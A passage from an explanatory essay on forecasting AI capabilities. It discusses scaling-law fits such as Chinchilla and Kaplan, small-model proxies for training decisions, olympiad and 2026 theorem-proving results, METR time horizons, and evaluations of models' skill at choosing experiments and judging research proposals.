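with k, a and C chosen to fit the results. They then extended this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave the loss at which a model should begin to do the task without fine-tuning, and they compared it with results from models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

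On all four tasks the researchers tried, the predicted loss was within 0.14 bits of the true loss. They then left out the strongest checkpoints to see how early they could have made a successful forecast. The table gives the results in training compute. The last column converts them to model size, assuming a developer increases parameters and data at the same rate.

| Task | How far ahead, in compute | Equivalent increase in model size |
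|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 2.1 times |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times | 2.0 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |

These are small increases in compute. GPT-3's 175-billion-parameter model took more than 13 times as much compute to train as its 13-billion-parameter model, so even the best of these forecasts would not have covered that gap. Once an ability has begun to improve, forecasts can reach much further. Snell and colleagues cite one by OpenAI that covered a 1,000-fold increase in compute.

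Snell and colleagues also already knew when the abilities appeared in the larger models, so these predictions were not true forecasts. They did make one forecast about an ability that had not yet appeared, solving the programming problems in a test called APPS. Even the largest of Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because they had no model that large trained on the same data as LLaMA 2.

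The forecast also has a large margin of error. It puts the threshold about 0.22 bits of loss beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, and in the earlier tests an error of up to 0.14 bits counted as a success.

Zhao and colleagues' later Qwen experiment supports part of the method, since it also found that more examples of a task let a small model learn it. But Snell and colleagues took their 3-billion-parameter checkpoints from a single training run, and a forecast from one run may not apply to the next if the point at which an ability appears depends partly on the random seed. Snell and colleagues also don't know why fine-tuning works. It may speed up a change that larger models go through without it, or it may bring out an ability that the small model already has.

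Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that training many small models instead of one could also give early warning. If 20% of runs at a given size learn a task, a single run will probably fail to learn it, but there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten runs will succeed. This works only with models large enough to have some chance of learning the task.

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of progress before its scores improve. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that models gradually learned useful internal features while still doing badly at a task, then suddenly mastered it. Such features could give earlier warning than test scores, but researchers have to know which features to look for. That is much easier for a task with a known algorithm than for a skill nobody has thought to test.

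## Small training runs as forecasts of large ones

Language models can gain individual abilities abruptly as they get larger, but their average loss usually falls along a smooth curve. Developers rely on that curve because they can rarely afford to train their largest model more than once. They test designs, data and training settings on small models, then extrapolate the results to the size they plan to build. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues note that most of the cost of developing a model now comes from experiments rather than final training runs. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one graphics chip.

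### The loss formula

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It predicts the pretraining loss L of a model with p parameters trained on d tokens of text:

L = e + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

Here e is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/pᵃ is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/dᵇ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to many training runs.

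Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 of Hoffmann's runs, which they read off a published graph. They got e = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. The original runs went up to about 16 billion parameters, so the last two rows below are extrapolations. (The losses use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.)

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total, including e |
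|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 0.80 | 0.83 | 3.44 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.16 | 0.15 | 2.13 |
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Multiplying both parameters and data by ten takes 100 times as much compute and cuts each of the two middle terms by a little more than half. The last two rows show Gopher and Chinchilla, real DeepMind models that used about the same compute. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, but the formula gives it the lower loss because it trained on nearly five times as much text.

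### How two groups drew opposite conclusions

Two years before Chinchilla, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that loss fell smoothly as compute grew, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. It concluded that the best use of compute was to train very large models on relatively little data, with 5.5 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as much data for every tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues, by contrast, recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. Over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, the first rule makes the model roughly 900 times larger and the second makes it 100 times larger.

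Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher than Gopher. By then the earlier advice had already influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

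Both groups had fitted smooth curves to many runs, so the quality of the fit could not show which was right. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found the causes of the disagreement by reproducing Kaplan's method and changing it step by step, across more than 900 training runs of models with 5 to 901 million parameters. They assumed that the best model size grows as a power of compute. An exponent of 0.5 means parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, and a higher one favours parameters.

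| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate over the course of each run | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate again, but with settings tuned for each model size | 0.50 |

All three important errors were worst in small models. Leaving out the last layer understated the computation by about 10% in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up, an opening period of about 1.6 billion tokens in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) gradually rises. Some of the small models should have finished training before the warm-up ended. Every model also had the same batch size, the amount of text processed between adjustments,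 so the small models received only a few hundred adjustments.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the failure to lower the learning rate on a schedule suited to the length of each run, but Porian and colleagues found that this mattered little. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) assumed that Hoffmann's formula was correct and used it to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's range of sizes. Like Kaplan, they left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. The simulated models gave an exponent close to 0.73, the figure Kaplan and colleagues had reached after adjusting for batch size. Kaplan and colleagues could therefore have obtained their result even if Hoffmann's law held exactly.

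Hoffmann and colleagues made a mistake too. One of their three methods fitted the formula directly, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The resulting constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods supported the 20 that Chinchilla used. The published constants were also rounded, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

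OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave a more successful example. OpenAI had predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its score on part of a programming test from runs that used at most a thousandth. Both predictions were close. OpenAI made the loss prediction soon after training began, which makes it stronger evidence than a curve that researchers check against results they already have.

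### Why small models need more tuning

Other researchers have had trouble finding reliable scaling laws in models below about 100 million parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues argue that the main reason is poor tuning. They fitted the loss formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions at 268 million. At each size they trained many copies with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, and used the best results for the fit.

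With 4 settings per size, the results showed no scaling law, and with 16 they were still too noisy to fit one reliably. A rough law appeared with 64, and with 256 the law predicted the larger models accurately. Other choices mattered less. Lourie and colleagues counted parameters in six ways and got a reasonable law each time. This is consistent with the findings of Porian and colleagues, who studied the best split between parameters and data. A formula can predict loss well and still be wrong about the best split, because quite different splits can produce almost the same loss. In the table above, the losses for Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 1%.

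Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random settings has a 28% chance of finding one that good for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. The small model will often look worse than it should, and a curve through both results will then exaggerate the benefit of scale. Porian and colleagues saw the same imbalance when their corrections greatly reduced the loss of small models but barely changed that of larger ones.

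Even a well-tuned law becomes less reliable far from the data. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to several independent samples, each with 128 runs per size. The curves agreed closely near the data, but their estimates of e, the loss that no amount of scale removes, varied widely. Hoffmann's and Besiroglu's constants show the same pattern. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, both sets give a loss of 2.53. For Chinchilla they give 1.92 and 1.97 respectively, and for a model with unlimited parameters and data, 1.69 and 1.82.

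This problem limited the test of where to put normalization layers. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Placing the layers before the main steps gave lower loss over the sizes they trained. When each design had its own value of e, the extrapolated curves eventually crossed and the other design had lower loss, but when both shared the same e, the curves did not cross. The researchers still preferred to put the layers first, partly because the other design was harder to tune at every size. That is a sensible reason, but it depends on judgement about which evidence to trust, because the formula alone would not have settled the choice.

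### From loss to particular tasks

A good forecast of loss is useful mainly if it helps predict what a model can do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues used 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024). They did not choose tasks for being hard to predict, and many were established tests, such as BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions. They counted a task as predictable if its score stayed close to a straight line when plotted against a simple function of the loss.

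Only 39% of the tasks met this standard. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Gadre and colleagues also reported that average accuracy was predictable but individual tasks were much noisier.

The 39% figure describes one set of models and tests, and a task can become more or less predictable when researchers change the details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with results from a second project. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first project but followed a clean trend in the second, which used more answer choices and differed in other ways. BoolQ showed no trend in the second project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of loss. The text used to measure loss can also change the result. On one reading test, models trained on one collection of web pages seemed to improve faster than models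 trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but slower when they measured it on computer code.

Loss is a better guide when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, whatever their size or design. A developer can therefore use loss to compare two designs without predicting any particular ability. This doesn't work for comparing two datasets, because changing the data changes which abilities go with a given loss.

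### Forecasting a score and ranking two options

A developer choosing between two sets of training data needs to know only which will produce the better large model, not the exact scores. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models predict this. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters, on each of 25 data sets, and repeated the runs with three random seeds. Across all pairs of data sets, the one that did better with 150-million-parameter models also did better at a billion parameters about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

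The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute. Extrapolating a curve has an advantage in principle, because it can predict that one data set will overtake another as models grow, but the fitted curves here were apparently too imprecise to benefit from this.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of prediction. They used models of up to a billion parameters to forecast the score of a 13-billion-parameter model, and 150-million-parameter models to predict how the 25 data sets would rank at a billion parameters.

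| Test | Error in the forecast score | Pairs of data sets ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 0.4% | 55% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 0.5% | 73% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 5.3% | 93% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 9.7% | 83% |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics problems) | 11.9% | 51% |

The SocialIQA forecast was almost exact, but the small models ranked the data sets little better than chance because their scores were too close together compared with the random variation late in training. Suppose two large models truly differ by one point, and the corresponding small models' scores differ by the same amount, apart from a random error of about one point in each score. The small models will then put them in the right order only about 76% of the time. An error shared by all the forecasts doesn't affect the ranking, so if every forecast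 is five points too high, the ranking is still perfect.

Heineman and colleagues found that the ratio of the spread of scores to this random variation was a good predictor of how often the ranking would hold for larger models. One way to improve the ratio is to measure the probability a model gives to the correct answer, even when it would not choose that answer. This raised the share of correct rankings from 55% to 80% on SocialIQA and from 51% to 90% on Minerva MATH, but the large models were scored with the new measure too. Magnusson and colleagues instead used small models' probabilities to predict which large models would solve more problems. Their predictions were right about 80% of the time for two programming tests, but hardly better than chance for two mathematics tests.

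A small test can also rank most pairs of options correctly and still lead to a bad choice. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates the most a decision could lose, given a published measure of agreement between a proxy test and the real outcome. With 25 data sets, there are 300 pairs. A small test that put the worst data set first and ranked all the others correctly would get only 24 pairs wrong. It would be 92% accurate, but a developer who relied on it would choose the worst data set. This pattern is unlikely, since small tests more often confuse options that are nearly equal. But the accuracy figure alone can't rule it out, so a developer should also ask how much the wrong rankings would hurt the final result.

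### Reproducing large failures in small models

Small models can also help researchers study failures that first appear in large ones. Several groups had found that large training runs became unstable, with the loss suddenly rising, at settings that had caused no trouble in smaller models. In 2023 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two of these failures in small models by raising the learning rate. In one, the numbers that control attention grow so large that an attention head attends almost entirely to a single token. In the other, the raw scores from which the model calculates its output probabilities drift far outside their normal range.

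The remedies that had worked in large models also worked in the small ones. Wortsman and colleagues also measured how quickly the attention logits grew with model size, predicted that a larger model would become unstable at a particular learning rate, and confirmed the prediction by training that model.

Wortsman's group used a high learning rate to produce in small models the failures that occur in large ones at ordinary settings, much as engineers test a small aircraft model in compressed air to approximate the airflow around a full-size aircraft. The group knew which failures to look for because they had already occurred in large runs. A developer who routinely tested small models at very high learning rates might have found these failures before they appeared in large runs, but would have needed some reason to think that failures at such unusual settings mattered.

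### Bends beyond the data

A curve fitted to small runs cannot reveal a change in the trend that occurs only at larger sizes. Suppose loss follows the formula up to 10 billion parameters and then stops falling. Every run below that size would give the same result as if the formula held at all sizes. More small runs would narrow the margin of error around the curve, but they would not make its predictions for larger models any more likely to be correct.

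Sometimes researchers expect a bend but can't tell how far away it is. A test score can't exceed 100%, for example, so it must level off somewhere. Suppose the score follows M × C/(C + H), where C is compute, M is the highest score the method can reach, and H is the compute needed to get halfway there. Compare a method with M = 40% and H = 100 with another that has M = 80% and H = 200:

| Compute | Score if the ceiling is 40% | Score if the ceiling is 80% |
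|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 20% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 78% |

At 5 units of compute, no ordinary test could distinguish the two methods. By 100 units the difference is clear, because the first method is already halfway to its ceiling.

This matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves of this general kind to reinforcement learning runs. They used the earlier results of a run that took 100,000 hours of graphics-chip time to predict its later ones. They also found that some methods that did best with little compute levelled off at lower performance and fell behind with more compute. Predicting the rest of a run that is well under way is much easier than predicting a large run from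 tiny ones, since the curve has already begun to level off.

The choice of formula can matter just as much. Hoffmann's formula adds separate terms for model size and data, so it assumes that extra parameters help equally however much data there is. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) raises the sum of these two terms to a further power, k, which lets the effects interact. Within the range of the paper's own runs, the old formula explained 99.2% of the variation in loss and the new one 99.8%. On three much larger runs, with about ten times the compute of any in that range, the old formula's average error was 5.2% and the new one's was 0.7%.

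An error of 5% is large, about four times the gap that Hoffmann's formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla. But three runs are a small sample, and on another group's data the two formulas did about equally well at the largest sizes, with errors of 2.5% and 2.3%. The new formula may be better in general, but fitting the data much more closely did not reliably make forecasts beyond that data much better.

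The GPT-4 report includes a test on which extending the trend from earlier models would have predicted the wrong direction of change. The test described bets whose results were misleading and asked whether each bet had been wise, given what the gambler knew beforehand. Larger models had been doing worse on it, but GPT-4 did far better than any of them.

A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence against the kind of threshold Yudkowsky expects, because the curve would look the same if the threshold lay beyond the largest run so far. The long record of smooth scaling gives some reason to expect the next tenfold increase in scale to be smooth, but much less for the next thousandfold increase.

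Someone who knows how a system works can predict a bend in a trend before it appears in the data. Hoffmann's formula, for example, assumes that the model keeps training on new text. A developer who runs out of new text and has to repeat old text can expect the data term to stop falling as predicted, even if every small run has matched the formula. Wheeler made this kind of forecast when he warned DuPont about an unknown neutron absorber.

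## From contest mathematics and short coding tasks to research

Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, but most people want to know what work it will be able to do. Researchers have tracked contest mathematics and short programming tasks especially closely because they can check the answers quickly and reliably. If progress on these tasks carries over to research, the scores could give early warning of AI that makes discoveries, including discoveries about how to build better AI.

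### The olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each, and about one in twelve wins a gold medal.

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their views of AI progress led to different forecasts, and they found one about the IMO. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave AI an 8% chance of reaching gold standard at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests. He fixed in advance which problem would count as hardest, usually problem 6 but sometimes problem 3.

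Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%, so Christiano counted that outcome as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was just slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

Both men thought gold unlikely. Some readers of the post gave it a higher chance. One said 30%, and a public prediction market stood at 58% until another reader bet it down to 40%.

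Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes multiply the odds by 2 and 2.3, so he considered a gold medal useful evidence but far from decisive. He thought it would have little bearing on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

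### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

Geometry was the first area of contest mathematics in which AI did well. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out in 2024 that a system combining a language model with older rule-based methods had solved 27 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, while gold medallists averaged 25.9.

In July 2024 two Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 points, one short of gold. The company's announcement, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), explains that people first translated the problems into a formal language, and that the programs took up to three days to solve some of them. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each read the problems in ordinary English and solved five of the six within the contest's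 time limit. Both scored 35 points, the threshold for gold. The prediction market paid out, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

His forecast about the hardest problem was more accurate. In 2024 his rule for identifying that problem picked problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve, although it did solve problem 6, which only five contestants managed. In 2025 the rule picked problem 6, and both companies' models failed to solve it. A juror from another mathematics contest had told Christiano in 2022 that gold would be much easier for a machine than the hardest problem, because some olympiad problems can be solved by mechanical methods that take people too long.

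The silver medal was a good warning of the gold one, since it came a year earlier on the same kind of test and the score was one point short of gold. By then researchers were also building harder tests. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that can take specialists hours or days. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them at the time. The following month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved about 25%.

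### The proofs of autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, AI systems settled three famous open problems.

The first was the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October and the next day translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI discusses the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture only in 2025.

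On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, and said he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

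Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with Lean versions. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the most important of the year in his field, "for now".

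### What the contest scores had predicted

Before AI won any of these medals, most AI researchers expected such results to take decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within about 22 years, and of solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within about 27. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, came three years after the survey.

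The mathematician Terence Tao was much closer on the date. In *Embracing Change and Resetting Expectations* (2023), he expected AI in 2026 to be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research, if used properly and with tools such as proof checkers. But he was predicting a much less advanced ability than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

The olympiad results were a fair sign that AI would eventually contribute to research, because success in both is judged by the same standard, a valid proof. A computer can check a proof whether it fills a page or 17 million lines, so a developer can keep rewarding a model for valid proofs as the problems get harder. AlphaGo Zero's learning method carried over to chess for much the same reason.

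Contest scores were a poor guide to when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. The silver medal came one year before the gold medals, and the gold medals came about 16 months before the proof, but nobody could have calculated the second interval from the first. A contest score doesn't show how far away the solution to an open problem is, because organisers choose problems that a talented teenager can solve in an afternoon, while an open problem may have no solution within anyone's reach.

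The contest results were an even poorer guide to the importance of what would follow. Dozens of students win gold every year, and hardly any of them ever settle a famous conjecture, so a forecaster who treated AI as one more gold medallist would have expected little. The maximum score is also 42 points, so after 2025 a model could improve its score by only one more problem, however much better it became.

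The proofs are a biased sample, because companies announce the problems their models solve. To estimate the chance that AI will solve another well-known problem soon, a forecaster would also need to know how often the same models have tried such problems and failed.

### Time horizons

A measure based on the length of tasks has no built-in maximum, since researchers can always add longer ones. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, introduced such a measure for software work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then had AI models attempt the same ones. They fitted a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

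p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t, and b is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. For example, if b is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The model would complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long, though it would perhaps need far less time itself.

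In early 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The table extends that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and compares it with later measurements.

| Model | Release | Horizon on the seven-month trend | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
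| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 hours | about 12 hours |

Horizons kept growing exponentially, as the trend implied, but much faster. They grew from 50 minutes to 12 hours in under a year, doubling about every three months. METR changed some of its tasks in January 2026, so the later figures are not strictly comparable with the first, but the gap between the trend and the results is so large that this change probably doesn't explain all of it. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revised tasks, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year and the pace before 2024 at about threefold.

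Forecasters who knew the trend well also guessed too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest measured horizon at the end of that year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She predicted 24 because progress might have sped up, and gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In early March, after seeing the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. Even if horizons had gone back to doubling every seven months, 12 hours in February would have become about 35 by the end of December.

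The forum post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, and could not keep doing so once that share was large. There was no clear sign of a slowdown by November, when METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some abilities as still improving exponentially.

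### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR's November update says in its full title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. A model with a horizon well beyond eight hours succeeds on most of them, so its estimated horizon depends on a few failures. Under the formula with b at 1, a model with a 20-hour horizon would complete about seven in ten eight-hour tasks, and one with a 60-hour horizon about nine in ten. A few lucky or unlucky runs could hide that difference. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

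Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes, the horizon would have to double about every 4.3 months to reach the low end of that interval and about every 1.8 months to reach the high end. Both doubling times are shorter than seven months, so the acceleration is fairly secure. But extending the two rates for another year would give horizons of about 37 hours and 280 days of round-the-clock human work.

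Adding longer tasks helps only if someone knows how long people take on them. Cotra points out that METR has few very long tasks and has had to guess the human times for these more often than it has measured them. Paying several experts to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, and the November update again relied on estimates for its longest tasks.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not raise difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are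 tenfold increases.

Models passed quickly through the easy range, which could have led a forecaster to expect too much afterward. Horizons instead grew even faster beyond 30 minutes, so the flat stretch makes the recent acceleration more impressive. Forecasts for longer tasks could still be wrong, because there could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, at lengths where METR has few measurements.

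### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

A program can check the results of METR's main software tasks, as it can check proofs in Lean, but it can't check the results of much research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They add that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results, so good scores may be weak evidence of how well AI does open-ended work. In their own first trial, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and wrote papers on it, which expert reviewers firmly rejected.

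A plausible reason for such a gap is that reinforcement learning works best when a developer can tell quickly whether an attempt succeeded. Nobody can do that for a choice of research direction, which may take years to produce results.

METR's November update included a few tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

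These results support the claim that a gap exists, but they are less useful for judging whether it is growing. An agent that fails at open-ended research today may still be far better at it than last year's agents, and a rejection alone would not show the improvement. Testing whether the gap is growing takes repeated measurements of both kinds of work, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to make.

### Choosing experiments

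Some of the best evidence against a wide gap comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models choose experiments. The model under test described each experiment in words. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran it on a single high-end chip and reported the results, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The eight tasks came from AI research and included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with up to 40 hours of chip time, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

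A model's "compute multiplier" is the chip time an expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and every three months after that.

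The sudden acceleration depends on the choice of measure. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores ignoring chip time, which doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break. The two measures can differ this much because scores rise slowly late in a run. Suppose an expert's score goes from 0.9 after 10 hours to 1.0 after 40. A model that is 0.1 ahead throughout reaches 1.0 after 10 hours, so its multiplier is 4, but its final score of 1.1 is only 10% higher than the expert's.

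TasteVal is also less open-ended than most research. Every submission got a score, usually in under ten minutes, and the model could use it to plan the next experiment. To see how much this helped, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the scores on four of the tasks:

| Model | Multiplier with scores | Multiplier without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

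Hiding the scores cut both multipliers by half or a little more. But the newer model was about eight times as efficient as the older one with scores and more than nine times as efficient without them, so on these tasks the newer model did not lose proportionally more when scores were hidden. With two models and four tasks, the margins of error are wide. Even without scores, there was still a right answer that a model could try to guess, and both models usually built their own tests in place of the hidden scores.

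The models had weaknesses that a higher multiplier could hide. The best human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also labelled 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and none had a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this may partly reflect how much can be invented with 40 hours of chip time.

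Jaffe and Sherburn then put their three-month doubling time into an existing model of AI progress. This raised from 51% to 88% the probability that better choice of experiments alone could set off runaway improvement, and brought the median date for superintelligence forward from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a rate measured on one chip, with quick and reliable scoring, also holds in laboratories that run experiments on thousands of chips. It also relies on the multiplier, and the final scores would have given a much slower rate.

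### Judging proposals

Models do much worse when they judge research before anyone has carried it out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to rate AI-written proposals for AI safety research. They selected 92 pairs in which a researcher had confidently rated one proposal much higher than the other. Other researchers' ratings favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time.

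Even that 60% is weak evidence of ability. On 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and the models in the study scored from 41% to 60%. For *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Claude Opus 5 had also scored near chance in August, although it roughly matched the experts on the four TasteVal tasks with visible scores. Skill at choosing experiments with quick feedback therefore poorly predicted skill at judging proposals without it.

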